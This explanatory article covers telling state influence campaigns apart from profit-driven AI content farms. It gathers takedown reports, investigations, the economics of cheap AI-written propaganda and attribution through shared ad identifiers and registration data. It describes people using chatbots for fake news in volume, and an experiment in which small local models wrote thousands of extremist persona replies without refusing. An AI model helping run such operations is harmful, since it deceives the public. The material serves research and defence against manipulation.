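# How to tell state influence campaigns from profit-driven content farms that use generative AI

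## State campaigns, firms for hire and content farms

An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Governments run some of these operations, and companies run others for paying clients. A content farm is a business that mass-produces pages, posts or videos on any subject to earn money from attention, and political content is often profitable. All three now use generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio and video on request, and their output can look alike. Attribution is the attempt to tell them apart by giving a reasoned statement of who is responsible for an operation, with a degree of confidence.

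In a hypothetical case, a Facebook page with a name like a local newspaper's posts a four-paragraph story accusing the energy minister of a small European country of selling its gas reserves to a foreign company. The story is false, and both the text and the photograph of a handshake are AI-generated. The post could come from a contractor working through a list of themes for a neighbouring country's ministry, or from an agency the opposition party hired for its campaign. It could also come from a man on another continent who tried football and diets first, and now posts about the minister because angry readers click and the clicks earn him advertising money. All three want the text to be believed and shared, so they could have given the same chatbot much the same request. An analyst who studies only the text will not find out who ordered it or where the money came from.

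### Operator, client and beneficiary

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes real counterparts of the contractor and the agency. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and this is a takedown report, a public account of operations that someone found and removed. The contractor's counterpart is a Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, who used Claude to write scripts, posts and staff contracts for a radio station that passed for a purely local one. Anthropic linked this person to Politology, an influence branch of the Russian mercenary company Wagner, which Russia's foreign intelligence service is thought to have taken over in late 2023. Anthropic called the operation state-directed, meaning that a government body tasks, pays or supervises the operator, directly or through a contractor. The agency's counterpart is LKM Company, a digital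 advertising business in France. It ran about 70 invented news sites whose politics, on Anthropic's reading, shifted with whoever was paying. That makes it a firm for hire, a company that runs covert influence work for clients. LKM's clients remain unconfirmed.

"State campaign" describes an operation by its client, "firm for hire" by its operator, and "content farm" by its source of income, so the categories can overlap. A firm can run a state campaign, and a content farm can rent its audience to a party in an election year. It is safer to ask separately who operates the assets (the accounts, pages, channels and websites), who commissions and pays for the work, if anyone does, and who gains if the audience believes the content.

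Analysts and journalists often merge these questions, usually by assuming that whoever benefits from a campaign also paid for it. A case from Bangladesh shows why that fails. Anthropic traced a stream of fabricated Bengali news to one person in Gaibandha District, who rotated through 29 Claude accounts and used a small program to request fixed batches of 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image prompts. The output was meant for livestreams aimed at rural supporters of the Awami League, a party out of power since the uprising of 2024. All of it favoured that party, and some of it also suited Indian interests. Yet Anthropic found no proof that the party directed or funded the work, and no evidence that any state was behind it. The operator is therefore known and there are two possible beneficiaries, but it is unclear who paid for the work, or whether anyone did. An unpaid supporter of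 the party or someone making a living from video advertising would leave much the same traces.

### The two models of 2016

Analysts still think of two patterns from the 2016 US presidential election. One was the Internet Research Agency, an organisation in St Petersburg that spread messages on social media to help Donald Trump and harm Hillary Clinton. The US special counsel Robert Mueller indicted 13 Russians in February 2018 in a case that centred on the agency. OCCRP's *The Secret Players Behind Macedonia's Fake News Sites* (2018) reports that, according to the indictment, the agency had a "data analysis group" for its American work. Anna Bogacheva, who oversaw the group for a time, travelled around the United States for about three weeks in June 2014 to gather material for an intelligence report. CNN reported that Facebook told congressional investigators it had sold around $100,000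 of political advertisements to a Russian troll farm. An organisation that pays for research trips and advertising does not need to make money from its readers.

The other pattern came from Veles, a town of 55,000 people in what is now North Macedonia. The journalist Samanth Subramanian, drawing on earlier press reports, wrote that at least 100 pro-Trump websites were registered there. Many were full of invented news, and automated advertising services such as Google's AdSense paid the sites for their traffic. The BBC's *The city getting rich from fake news* describes how one young man, "Goran", copied stories from right-wing American sites, gave them catchier headlines, paid Facebook to show them to Americans and collected the advertising revenue when they clicked.

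Heather Hughes, a research student from Haifa, went to Veles to ask why the operators of fake news pages there had favored Trump. According to the University of Haifa's *The Recipe for Fake News* (2020), they first published false stories against both candidates, then noticed that pages attacking Trump drew few likes and shares while those attacking Clinton did very well. Hughes also enrolled in a local course on making money from viral content, whose syllabus did not include political fake news.

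In April 2016 the *Washington Examiner* found Macedonian names and addresses in the registration records of several such sites and wrote that they were "presumably designed to sway undecided voters" towards Trump, as Global Voices (2016) recounted that July. The records were good evidence of who ran the sites, but the newspaper guessed their purpose from who stood to benefit, and for most of the town that guess seems to have been wrong.

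OCCRP, a network of investigative reporters, and its partners found that Trajche Arsov, a lawyer in his thirties, had registered the first of the Veles politics sites with his brother in September 2015, after briefly trying a site about cars. Contrary to the popular story of apolitical teenagers, Arsov called himself a libertarian and admired two Republican senators. He employed American and British writers, and one of his American partners later ran for the Nevada State Assembly as a Republican. But he also said he had tried liberal content and dropped it because he could find ten conservative Facebook groups for every liberal one. He had both political and financial reasons to publish conservative content, and it is hard to say how much each counted.

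The reporters found no connection between Bogacheva and the sites, and Arsov denied any. But immigration records put her in Macedonia in June 2015, three months before the brothers registered their site, and Macedonian officials told the reporters that they were examining possible links. The travel records alone could have made a Kremlin project seem plausible. American voters had little to help them tell the two groups apart, since both pushed material that favoured Trump, and some of the Veles producers told CNN that they too had bought Facebook advertisements.

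### Degrees of closeness to a state

A government can be involved in an operation in several ways. It may direct the operation, choosing the themes and supervising the staff. It may commission the operation and leave the daily work to a contractor. It may subsidise an outlet whose editors already share its views, without asking them for anything in particular. All three count as state direction in the sense given above, though subsidy barely does. A government may also just amplify content that an outsider made for their own reasons, by repeating it on its own channels. The outsider is then at most state-aligned, meaning that they repeat a government's positions but nobody has shown that the government directs them.

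The European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, sorts channels into four grades, two overt and two covert. The overt grades are official state channels, such as those of foreign ministries, and state-controlled outlets. The covert grades are state-linked and state-aligned channels. According to the EEAS's third report, which introduced the scheme, state-linked channels have a tie to the state that they do not disclose, while state-aligned channels match a state's line in practice but cannot be directly linked to it. EEAS (2026), the service's fourth report on what it calls foreign information manipulation and interference, applies the grades to about 3,000 channels that recurred most often in the incidents it recorded during 2025. Official state channels made up 2.5 per cent, state-controlled outlets 7 per cent, state-linked channels 4.5 per cent and state-aligned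 channels 86 per cent (a later chapter of the same report puts the last figure at 91).

The grades run from open to hidden, but a hidden link to a state is not necessarily a weaker one. A secret contractor may work under closer supervision than an openly state-run broadcaster. The largest grade by far is for cases with no proven link, so it can include well-hidden state assets, sincere sympathisers and people who copy whatever is free. Arsov's first site carried a number of stories favourable to Russia, and he said this was because such material was readily available. An analyst grading that site on its content alone could have called it state-aligned but would have learned very little about who ran it.

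The EEAS considers which channels appear in the same incidents as well as their content. It reports that the 65 per cent of incidents it could not attribute showed signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese assets, which is a good reason for suspicion. However, the service mainly monitors these two states and warns that its sample does not represent the whole field, so the 86 per cent should not be read as a share of political content online.

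An EEAS finding also shows that an account's link to a state can come from a particular job it was hired to do. A network of fake accounts on X boosted posts from Operation Overload, which is aligned with Russia, and from Spamouflage, which is aligned with China. Accounts outside the two operations rarely boosted posts from either. The EEAS infers that the network's operators receive lists of posts to promote and that different customers can hire them.

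### The Breakout Scale

How far an operation spreads is a separate question from who runs it. In *The Breakout Scale* (2020), Ben Nimmo proposed a way to compare operations by their spread. Outsiders rarely know what an operator hopes to achieve, so they cannot measure success directly. Nimmo therefore used only what researchers can observe from the moment of posting: the number of platforms, the number of communities, and who picks the material up.

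Category One covers content that stays in one community on one platform. OpenAI gave this rating to a cluster of accounts it named "Tech and Tariffs". Category Two covers content that reaches several platforms but only one community, or several communities on only one platform. Anthropic put LKM's sites here because it saw no spread beyond the network's own activity, despite at least 8,913 articles. Category Three covers content that reaches both several platforms and several communities. Category Four covers content that spreads beyond social media into mainstream media. The Bangui operation received this rating because its scripts aired daily on FM radio and local news outlets picked up the material. An operation reaches Category Five when celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it. Category Six is for operations that trigger a policy response or other concrete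 action, or that include a call for violence. Taken literally, the condition about violence would put an operation in the top category even if almost nobody saw it.

The boundaries between categories are less clear in practice than on paper. Anthropic rated the Bangladeshi videos Category Three because matching material appeared on several channels across three platforms, although it stated that it had no evidence of a wider audience. It gave only Category Two to a network of about a thousand fake accounts aimed at Malaysia, which also used several platforms without reaching authentic communities. It is not obvious why the ratings differ. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* raises the more basic objection that the scale suits operations that need to go viral but is limited for those that do not depend on wide exposure.

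The scale is of little help for attribution, and a high category is not a sign of state involvement. Content farms need large audiences because they make their money from them, and the Facebook pages tied to the Arsov brothers' sites had more than two million followers. Many state-aligned operations attract far smaller audiences. Among the long-running ones that the EEAS followed in 2025, it found that only the Russia-aligned Storm-1516 drew real engagement and entered genuine public debate.

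### What generative AI changed

In 2016, language was an obstacle for foreign publishers, so weak or copied English could be a clue to a site's origin. Many of the young publishers in Veles had shaky English, so they plagiarised. Arsov wanted original articles because Google's rules for its advertising partners required them, and he had to find native speakers to write them. One American wrote at least 670 pieces for him under a pseudonym. A chatbot can now write such articles for almost nothing.

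It does the same for states and for firms. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes a group of users, probably in China, who wrote their requests in Simplified Chinese and received English posts written as if by Americans of various backgrounds. LKM published in about 20 languages. It also had Claude rewrite the same news story with opposite political slants for different audiences. A steady ideological slant is therefore weaker evidence of the author's loyalties than it may once have been, because the operator can easily change it.

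The use of AI does not point to a state either. The EEAS counted 147 incidents involving AI in 2025, 27 per cent of all the incidents it detected, up from 41 the year before. But The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026) observes that people seeking profit are filling the same feeds with synthetic material, because platforms pay for attention. It cites a sample of 65,000 English-language web pages from 2020 to 2025 in which more than half were AI-generated. Proof that a machine wrote a post therefore does little to identify who is behind it. The scale and polish of an operation are also weak evidence. Anthropic no longer treats sophistication as a reliable sign of who is responsible for a cyber-attack, and the lone operator in Gaibandha suggests that the same is true of propaganda.

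Operators still make mistakes. Investigators found leftover AI prompts and error messages on a group of about a dozen seemingly independent news sites. These showed only that the operators used a language model, as nearly all operators do. The investigators linked the network to a government through its core domain, which was registered by a company founded by the Chinese state broadcasters CCTV and CGTN.

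## How AI lowers the cost of running a political content farm

A content farm makes a profit when its pages earn more than they cost to fill and keep online. The operator picks a subject that people react to, produces posts about it and distributes them. Platforms, advertisers or readers then pay the operator, who builds a new account whenever a platform removes one. Generative AI has made the posts almost free to produce, but it has lowered the cost of the other steps much less.

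### A network in Sri Lanka

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Hate for profit* (2025) describes one such business in unusual detail. The institute, which studies extremism, and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit newsroom in London, together found 128 Facebook pages and groups operating from Sri Lanka, nearly all aimed at British readers. The 89 pages had more than 1.47 million followers and the 39 groups had 150,000 members. The combined total is about 1.6 million, but it probably includes some people more than once.

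More than 90 per cent of the pages and groups carried posts about migration to the UK, most of them hostile. Posts called migrants "invaders", demanded mass deportations and falsely announced that the prime minister, Keir Starmer, had resigned. The operator, Geeth Sooriyapura, runs an online academy that teaches people to earn money on Facebook. According to Tamil Guardian's *Sri Lankan influencer cashes in on UK anti-migrant disinformation*, he told the reporters that he targets "old people … because they are the ones who don't like immigrants". His students can choose subjects such as religion, nail art and politics, but he tells them that politics reliably goes viral and that immigration is a "strong trigger".

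His training videos show how to ask ChatGPT for trending news and turn the answers into posts. They also claim that AI-generated short videos go viral up to ten times faster than other formats, though he sells lessons and may be exaggerating. The network's most popular AI image, which received 123,000 likes, showed soldiers on the cliffs of Dover with a caption asking whether the military should secure the borders. An AI video showed a naval ship ploughing into dinghies full of asylum seekers. AI helped the network produce posts in volume, but its most viewed post, with 8.3 million views, used images of a real anti-migrant rally in London in September 2025.

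The operators created or repurposed most of the pages between April and September 2025. One page had belonged to a Mexican church. Fifty-six of the pages bought advertisements from Meta, Facebook's owner. Two politicians from the right-wing party Reform UK shared the network's posts. The ten most viewed posts received 45 million views in total.

Sooriyapura claims to have earned $300,000 from his pages. In a screen recording, he showed earnings of $1,400 from one page in a month, around a third of the average yearly income in Sri Lanka. The larger figure deserves some doubt because it also advertises his academy, but there is better evidence that he worked for money. The academy's videos featured pages from the network, and on the day of the London rally he used his personal Facebook page to ask collaborators how far their "UK pages" had reached. Some pages occasionally posted in favour of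 immigration, which would be odd for a committed opponent of it. He denied wrongdoing and said he only teaches people to make money on Facebook.

Meta said it removed the pages that broke its rules on inauthentic behaviour, but the trade continued. DeSmog's *Sri Lankan ‘Grifters’ Pumping Out AI ‘Energy Policy Rage Bait’* (2026) found Sri Lankan operators pushing AI posts about energy policy to British users in April. A month later, the BBC traced a page named "Great British People", supposedly based in Yorkshire, to someone in Sri Lanka, the Daily Mirror (2026) reported.

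With generative AI, an operator no longer needs to understand the posts. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The devout Muslim making a living from Islamophobic AI slop* (2026) profiles a man in Pakistan who ran a page called Britain Today, with 192,000 followers, alongside accounts devoted to the Quran. He had paid other creators for lessons and watched tutorials, one of which showed how to paste a news summary from Google's chatbot into a video editor that generated the clip, then have ChatGPT make the thumbnail. He said his English was poor and that he had not looked at the videos' content. The reporters doubted that he could have missed the visual clues, but he could evidently run the page without reading it.

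### What the platforms pay for

Facebook's main scheme for paying creators is Content Monetization, which Meta assembled from several older schemes in 2024. It is open by invitation only and covers public videos, stories, photos and text posts, according to Cinque's *Why Meta is paying for controversial content* (2026). Meta shows creators an approximate rate per 1,000 "qualified views", which are the views it accepts for payment, but does not disclose how it weighs watch time and engagement in setting that rate. Meta's *New tips to help you earn on Facebook Content Monetization* (2026) puts total payments for 2025 at nearly $3 billion, 60 per cent of it for Reels, Facebook's short videos.

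Meta also pays established creators from other platforms to post on Facebook. According to The Next Web's *Facebook will pay TikTok and YouTube creators up to $3,000 a month*, it offers $1,000 a month for three months to people with at least 100,000 followers on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube, and $3,000 a month to those with a million. They must post at least 15 Reels in 30 days. AI-generated material qualifies if it is original to the creator.

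X replaced its revenue-sharing scheme with Original Content Rewards in September 2026. An account now needs a paid subscription, 500 verified followers and 500,000 views on users' home timelines within 90 days, according to The Next Web's *X shuts down revenue sharing on September 7*. Only unique views by paying subscribers earn money, and at least half of the post must be visible, according to Net Influencer's *X Details Eligibility Rules for New Original Content Rewards Program*. Creators whom X had suspended from the old scheme for breaking its rules cannot apply, The Desk (2026) reported. In March X had proposed to stop rewarding posts about the politics of countries other than the creator's own, which would have hurt foreign farms far more. Its owner, Elon Musk, dropped the plan after some users complained, according to Social Media Today.

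YouTube gives creators 55 per cent of net advertising revenue from ordinary videos and 45 per cent from Shorts, its short-video format. It has announced that it will raise the viewing requirement for new applicants to its revenue-sharing programme to 8,000 hours in a year or 20 million Shorts views in 90 days. Applicants will also need 1,000 subscribers. Channels already in the programme will keep their place.

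All three platforms have separate rules that can withhold payment for hateful or misleading posts. Under Meta's rules, for example, inflammatory content about immigration may earn less. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that Meta enforced this rule poorly against the Sri Lankan pages.

Platform payments are only one source of income. *Facebook's News Slop Economy* (Lavigne, Desblancs-Patel and colleagues, 2026) traces 340 Facebook pages, operated largely from Vietnam, that send readers to websites full of invented news. Google's ad systems and other automated exchanges place ads on those sites, so companies and public bodies in Canada and elsewhere unknowingly fund them. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) found that some operators of racist AI video accounts also sell goods on TikTok for a commission. Tang and Wikström describe a growing industry of middlemen who sell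 lessons.

Fraud can pay better than any of these, because an operator can make much more from followers by cheating them than by showing them advertisements. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2024) investigated a network that drew American readers with posts about the US election. Administrators of one page offered tickets to supposedly fixed betting for $4,250. The reporters obtained a bitcoin address used by another such page, which had only about 70,000 followers, and found nearly $1 million in transactions there.

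### The break-even point

The number of views that an item needs to pay for itself is:

views needed = 1,000 × cost per item / revenue per 1,000 views

If a farm earned a hypothetical $5 per 1,000 views, an article that cost $5 to produce would need 1,000 views to break even, while one that cost 2 cents would need four.

Actual revenue can be far lower. *Fake Holocaust AI slop is flooding social media* cites a BBC report on an account that claimed to have earned £16,000 in four months from more than 1.2 billion views. That is about 1.3 pence, or 1.8 US cents, per 1,000 views. The figure is only one account's claim, but it shows how wide the range may be.

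The standard reference on cost is Musser's *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023), which uses press reports on wages and workloads at Russian propaganda shops, including the Internet Research Agency. Staff earned $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and wrote 5 to 25 posts each hour, so a post cost between 6 cents and $1.91, averaging 44 cents. OpenAI's GPT-4 could write a short post for about a quarter of a cent.

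| Item | Cost | Views needed at $5 per 1,000 | Views needed at 1.8 cents per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article by a person (illustrative) | $5 | 1,000 | about 278,000 |
| Short post by a person (Musser's average) | $0.44 | 88 | about 24,400 |
| Article by AI (illustrative) | $0.02 | 4 | about 1,100 |
| Short post by GPT-4 at 2023 prices (Musser) | $0.0024 | fewer than 1 | about 133 |

AI matters most to farms with low revenue per view, which could never have paid writers. The Pakistani page owner said he made around $1,500 a month from Britain Today. Publishing ten items a day would have cost him that whole amount at $5 each, but only $6 a month at 2 cents each.

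An article today probably costs less than two cents to generate. In 2023, GPT-4 cost $0.00006 per token (a fragment of a word), so an article of 1,000 tokens would have cost 6 cents. Musser noted that OpenAI already offered an older model, GPT-3.5, at a thirtieth of that price, which works out to a fifth of a cent per article. An operator who runs a free model on their own computer now pays only for the machine and the electricity.

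But cheaper tokens explain less of the fall in costs than one might expect. Musser thought that most propagandists would still have a person check what the model wrote, and worked out the cost of a usable post like this:

cost per usable post = (cost of checking one output + model's fee) / share of outputs that are usable

Musser assumed that checking a post takes a tenth to half as long as writing one. On average, the language model became worth using once a quarter of its outputs were usable. If three quarters were usable, the cost of content fell by more than 67 per cent, which would save over $3 million in a campaign of ten million posts.

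In a case from the middle of those ranges, writing a post costs 44 cents. Checking a model's output takes a sixth of the time, so it costs about 7.3 cents. The model's fee is 1 cent per output and three quarters of the outputs are usable, so each usable post costs 11.1 cents. Making the model free would lower that only to 9.8 cents, while keeping the fee and skipping the checks would lower it to 1.3 cents. Operators who do not care what they publish therefore save the most, and a content farm can skip checks more easily than a ministry with a message to deliver. The owner of Britain Today said he did no checking.

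Musser also asked whether AI companies could make their models too costly to misuse by detecting and banning propagandists. They could if the only alternative were writing by hand, since a detection rate of 10 per cent per post would leave the propagandist better off without the model. But if a freely downloadable model is 90 per cent as good, the propagandist can switch to it, so even ideal detection adds less than $250,000 to the cost of ten million posts.

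Olejnik's *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) tested whether such free models are good enough. He ran four small models on ordinary hardware, including Gemini Nano, which comes with Google's Chrome browser. Each model wrote as eight invented commenters, from far left to far right, each with a set tone and manner. The models replied to 180 discussions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. They answered either the original post or the comment that had changed the poster's mind.

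The models produced 11,520 replies and never refused. A separate run of Qwen3, one of the tested models, scored how well each reply matched the assigned character, and the averages were around 4 out of 5. The choice of character mattered more than the choice of model. When the far-left and far-right characters had to answer a counter-argument, the share of their replies that counted as extreme rose from 42–64 per cent, depending on the model, to 69–85 per cent. The models were worse at following simple instructions about length. At most a quarter of direct replies came close to the requested 300 characters.

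Olejnik's experiment supports the claim that a cheap computer can produce political comments in a consistent voice. He concludes more broadly that fully automated influence operations are technically feasible on such machines, but he used no human raters and did not measure persuasion. He also posted nothing online, so the experiment leaves out the expensive part of running a content farm, which is losing accounts when platforms delete them.

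### Accounts become the main cost

Musser left accounts out of the calculation but warned that maintaining a large stock of fake ones often costs more than the content. They can be added to the formula by spreading the cost of building an account over everything it publishes before a platform removes it:

views needed = 1,000 × (cost per item + cost of account / items published before removal) / revenue per 1,000 views

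Suppose building a page and its following costs $200 in advertisements and labour, again an invented figure. If the page lasts for 400 posts, this adds 50 cents to the cost of each post, twenty-five times the cost of the AI text. At $5 per 1,000 views, each post then needs 104 views to break even instead of four. If Facebook removes the page after 40 posts, each post needs 1,004 views, slightly more than the article by a human writer did, so fast removal can cancel the entire saving from AI.

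Payment thresholds have the same effect, because a replacement account has to qualify again. If viewers watch a video for five minutes on average, a new YouTube channel needs 96,000 views to reach the 8,000 hours of watch time required before it can earn advertising money.

*Paid actors, AI writing* (Tani, 2026), an investigation for the news site Semafor, gives the clearest view of these costs. Tani and two researchers from Riddance AI, a company that tracks AI-made content, examined about a dozen YouTube channels whose hosts seemed to be ordinary Americans or Canadians angry at Democratic politicians. The hosts were actors reading scripts that appeared to be written wholly or partly by AI. Several channels used the same music and phrases, and many headlines were false. One headline said New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, was panicking over hotel closures, but the video's script contained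 no such claim. Riddance counted more than 45 million views and 90,000 comments within months.

The channels were traced to Caleb Chan, who graduated from the University of Chicago in 2025 and runs a company called Virelox. He called his hosts "ghost creators" and had first used them to promote apps for business clients. One actor said the videos were paid advertisements and that his broker was "Casgains", the name of another of Chan's ventures. A second actor said his channels were his own and expressed his own politics. An internal dashboard, which anyone could find through Google, tracked the channels under the label "anti-Dem".

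In one advertisement, Virelox offered hosts $26 per video, a thousand times the cost of an AI article in the table. At the illustrative rate of $5 per 1,000 views, a video needs 5,200 views to cover that fee, and one of the network's August videos had 474,000. At that rate, 45 million views would earn $225,000, roughly in line with Tani's estimate that a small company with such an audience can make tens or even hundreds of thousands of dollars a month.

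Losing channels was part of the business. Chan wrote that he had lost 95 per cent of his channels in January, and in April he reported 106 in operation, with a target of 300 by May. After Tani's article, YouTube terminated 20 channels for spam, including all 13 that the article had named, according to Semafor's *YouTube cracks down on ‘ghost creators’* (2026). AI videos also frequently target California's governor, Gavin Newsom. Semafor's *The AI news accounts hyping a blue state dystopia* reported that his office says it helped YouTube find more than 700 accounts that the company removed after January.

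Accounts seem to survive longer on Facebook. *Truth, a casualty in Meta’s content monetization program* (Docot, 2026) reports that the Philippine fact-checking site VERA Files found in its own records five pages that Meta still allowed to earn money, even though the site had repeatedly flagged them for disinformation. Two of the pages had been allowed to earn money since 2019. *Banned but still paid* (Euronews, 2026) describes a study with similar findings on pages that fact-checkers had flagged more than ten times, some of which earned money even after a suspension.

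A new page can also find an audience quickly. Docot describes PH News Now, a page created on 21 April 2026. Within two weeks it had posted six clips of an AI-generated newsreader promising parents money for school supplies. The clips, each uploaded twice, drew more than 1.5 million views. Operators can spread the risk over many pages. *Inside the Business of Monetizing American Hate From Cambodia* (Center for the Study of Organized Hate, 2026) describes a Cambodia-linked network of more than 500.

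### Most posts fail

The typical cheaply made post probably has very few readers. The pages that Lavigne and colleagues studied published 355,296 posts from 2025 onwards and received about 95 million reactions, comments and shares, an average of 267 per post. A few hits usually account for much of such a total, so most posts will have received fewer than that.

A farm can make a profit even if almost all of its posts go unread. At 2 cents each, 1,000 posts cost $20. If 999 of them reach nobody and one gets 10,000 views, the farm earns $50 at the illustrative rate, a $30 profit. With writers at $5 a post, the same result would lose $4,950. AI gives an operator many more chances at a popular post for the same money, so a large number of unread posts is weak evidence about whether the farm is profitable.

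The objection is stronger when applied to income. At 1.8 cents per 1,000 views, that one successful post earns 18 cents and the farm loses money. Even the Sri Lankan network's biggest post, with 8.3 million views, would have earned about $150 at that rate, compared with $41,500 at $5 per 1,000. The public record is also biased towards success, because journalists investigate pages that have grown large and many of the earnings figures come from people selling courses. Nobody has counted the students who paid for lessons and never earned the money back. Most farms may well fail, and some of the steadiest profits may go to the people teaching the courses.

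Some of the audience is real, however. The dashboard for one ghost-creator channel listed its viewers as 85 per cent American, 80 per cent male and 80 per cent over 55. Riddance believed most commenters on similar channels were genuine users, and said the alternative was a fake-comment operation too sophisticated for it to detect. This evidence does not establish that viewers believed what they heard.

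### How engagement leads to a government's themes

Cheap posts also let a farm test what people want for less money. Trying ten subjects with 50 posts on each costs $10 at 2 cents a post, where it would once have cost $2,500. The farm then posts more on the subjects that succeed and drops the rest. Cinque cites research that linked moral and emotional language to more sharing, and found that misinformation provoked more outrage than trustworthy news. Effects varied, and many angry posts get little attention. But over thousands of attempts, even a modest advantage will lead a farm to favour subjects such as immigration, crime, national decline and corrupt leaders.

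A government that wants to weaken a rival country has reason to choose the same subjects as a content farm, because both need material that the country's public will react to. They can therefore end up covering the same subjects without any contact. Copying makes their content even more similar, as with the pro-Russian stories on Arsov's first site in Veles. An operator who asks a chatbot for trending news may pick up a state's talking points without knowing where they came from.

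Several farms seem to choose their political content according to what attracts viewers. The Vietnamese-run network used one story template for politicians from opposing parties. One of the bearded hosts in Tani's investigation, "Felmon", spent months denouncing Donald Trump on YouTube. His videos lost viewers, the channel stopped in May, and a few weeks later he appeared on a pro-Trump channel to attack Democrats. Chan denies any connection with the second channel.

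Graphika's *Pundit by Prompt* shows how closely state campaigns and profit-driven content farms can resemble each other. In May and June 2026, Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, found more than 150 accounts and channels that used a recurring cast of AI personas to comment on world affairs. The content had an anti-Western bias that would suit several governments. But the personas also talked about investing in gold and silver, and Graphika thinks some of the accounts and channels may exist to make money.

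Before Tani traced the ghost creators, people close to Governor Newsom privately suspected that a foreign power was behind the wave of AI videos, perhaps to damage a presidential campaign in 2028. The Riddance researchers suspected a political group. Chan told Semafor that he had no political clients and took no political sponsorship, and Tani concluded that he wanted the largest audience he could get. After YouTube closed the channels, Chan presented himself as having a cause and said his studio had exposed "hypocritical socialists like Mamdani".

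## Linking the assets and locating the operator

Content farms and governments can choose the same themes independently, so finding out what else the same people run is more useful than rereading the posts. A single fake local newspaper may not reveal who runs it, but an operator with 80 of them has probably left a clue to their identity in at least one through carelessness.

Operators reuse advertising accounts, servers, page designs and registration details because building every site by hand is expensive, and this leaves matching traces across their sites. Each match can also have an innocent cause, so the analyst has to judge how likely that is.

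### How rare a match has to be

The weight of a match depends on how common the shared feature is. In terms of odds:

odds after the match = odds before × (chance of a match if one operator runs both sites / chance of a match if the sites are unrelated)

Suppose an analyst starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that two political news sites have the same operator. The analyst then finds that both carry the same advertising identifier, which appears on only 1 site in 100,000. If an operator with two sites uses the same identifier on both half the time, the match is 0.5 / 0.00001 = 50,000 times more likely with one operator than with two. The odds become 50 to 1, a probability of about 98 per cent.

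If the two sites share only a hosting provider, a company that rents out server space, and 1 site in 20 uses it, the match is much weaker evidence of a common operator than a shared identifier. Even if the operator used no other provider, the match would be only 1 / 0.05 = 20 times likelier for sites with a common operator than for unrelated sites. The odds that the two sites have the same operator would rise to 1 to 50, about 2 per cent. In a list of a million sites, about 10 would carry the identifier and 50,000 would use the provider.

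Four weak matches, each with a 1-in-20 chance of occurring by coincidence, would together be stronger evidence than the identifier if they were independent. They rarely are, because a beginner who buys a cheap hosting package often gets the same page design and add-ons as thousands of other customers.

DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) applies the same idea without calculations. It treats shared tracking identifiers, author accounts and email addresses as strong signals, and shared server addresses, page designs and images as supporting signals. It treats a common hosting provider or popular add-on as context, and DFRLab never groups sites on context alone.

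### Advertising and analytics identifiers

A site that shows Google ads carries the identifier of the AdSense account that collects the money. A site that uses Google Analytics to count visitors carries a similar code. For *Leveraging Google's Publisher-specific IDs to Detect Website Administration*, Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2022) crawled the front pages of 962,000 popular websites in April 2021 and found 71,745 AdSense identifiers. About 63,000 of them appeared on only one site, so a match between sites is usually strong evidence that they are linked.

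Many sites that share an advertising identifier have different owners. The blogging service Blogger places its own AdSense identifier on its customers' pages, and a search engine for website code found it on more than 364,000 sites. Other middlemen who manage advertising for small publishers do the same. A typing error or an old code that nobody removed can also link unrelated sites. An analyst should therefore check how many sites carry an identifier before relying on it.

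Mintal, Kalman and Fabián (2021), in *Hide and seek in Slovakia*, applied the method to Slovak sites that a media watchdog had listed as untrustworthy. Several sites making dubious health claims shared an AdSense identifier, and a journalist traced them to a young man who seemed to run them purely for profit. Another network centred on an IT services company, whose identifiers had at various times linked a notorious political site to a well-known actor's website and to a newspaper published by a government-funded cultural institution. The company may simply have maintained all three websites, so the shared identifiers don't establish a state connection. Mintal and colleagues noted that the institution had also published pro-Kremlin material, which is a reason to investigate further but doesn't prove a common purpose.

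The actor's site later dropped the identifier, and the link is now visible only in archived copies. The lack of a shared identifier between sites is weak evidence that they are unrelated. None of the twelve sites that DFRLab examined in its Armenian investigation shared a tracking identifier with another, yet ten of them formed a cluster on other grounds.

### Registration, servers and dates

WHOIS, the public record of who registered a domain, used to name the owner, but much of it is now hidden for privacy. In a test of ten registration agents for Dutch domains, *Domijn* (2026) found that eight published the customer's email address but most other details were missing. The remaining data can be very useful. In *Can LLMs Reason About Brand Ownership?* (2026), AI models had to decide whether a company owned a given domain, and access to registration data raised their scores by 0.47 to 0.65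 on a scale from 0 to 1.

False registration details can still connect sites. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) lists at least 43 throwaway email addresses used to register clusters of fake French news sites. The addresses don't identify anyone, but each one links the sites in its cluster. Shared details can also have an innocent explanation, usually a web designer who registers domains for many clients or a privacy service that enters its own details for all its customers.

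A shared server is better evidence of a link between sites than a shared hosting provider, because it hosts fewer sites. It may still host hundreds, since small sites often share a machine, so the analyst needs to know what else is on it.

Creation dates help link assets when many appear together. The operators of CopyCop, a network of fake news sites, registered 120 of the sites between 10 and 12 May 2024, according to Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024). People with no connection to each other also start sites at the same time, when an election approaches or when a teacher of a course like Sooriyapura's sets the class an exercise. The dates on articles are less reliable than registration dates because the publisher chooses them. Heppell, Bontcheva and Scarton (2023) found articles with false publication dates on two sites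 that spread state-backed disinformation.

### Posting times, page histories and text

Posting times can reveal the operators' working hours. When Meta removed a large Chinese network in 2023, it reported that clusters of accounts posted at times that suggested daily office schedules, according to SecurityWeek. However, scheduling software can produce the same regularity, many countries share a time zone, and a content farm may keep regular office hours just as a ministry does. One account in DFRLab's Armenian data averaged more than 325 posts a day, and 93.9 per cent of its posts in 2026 were reposts. This suggests automation but does not show who set it up.

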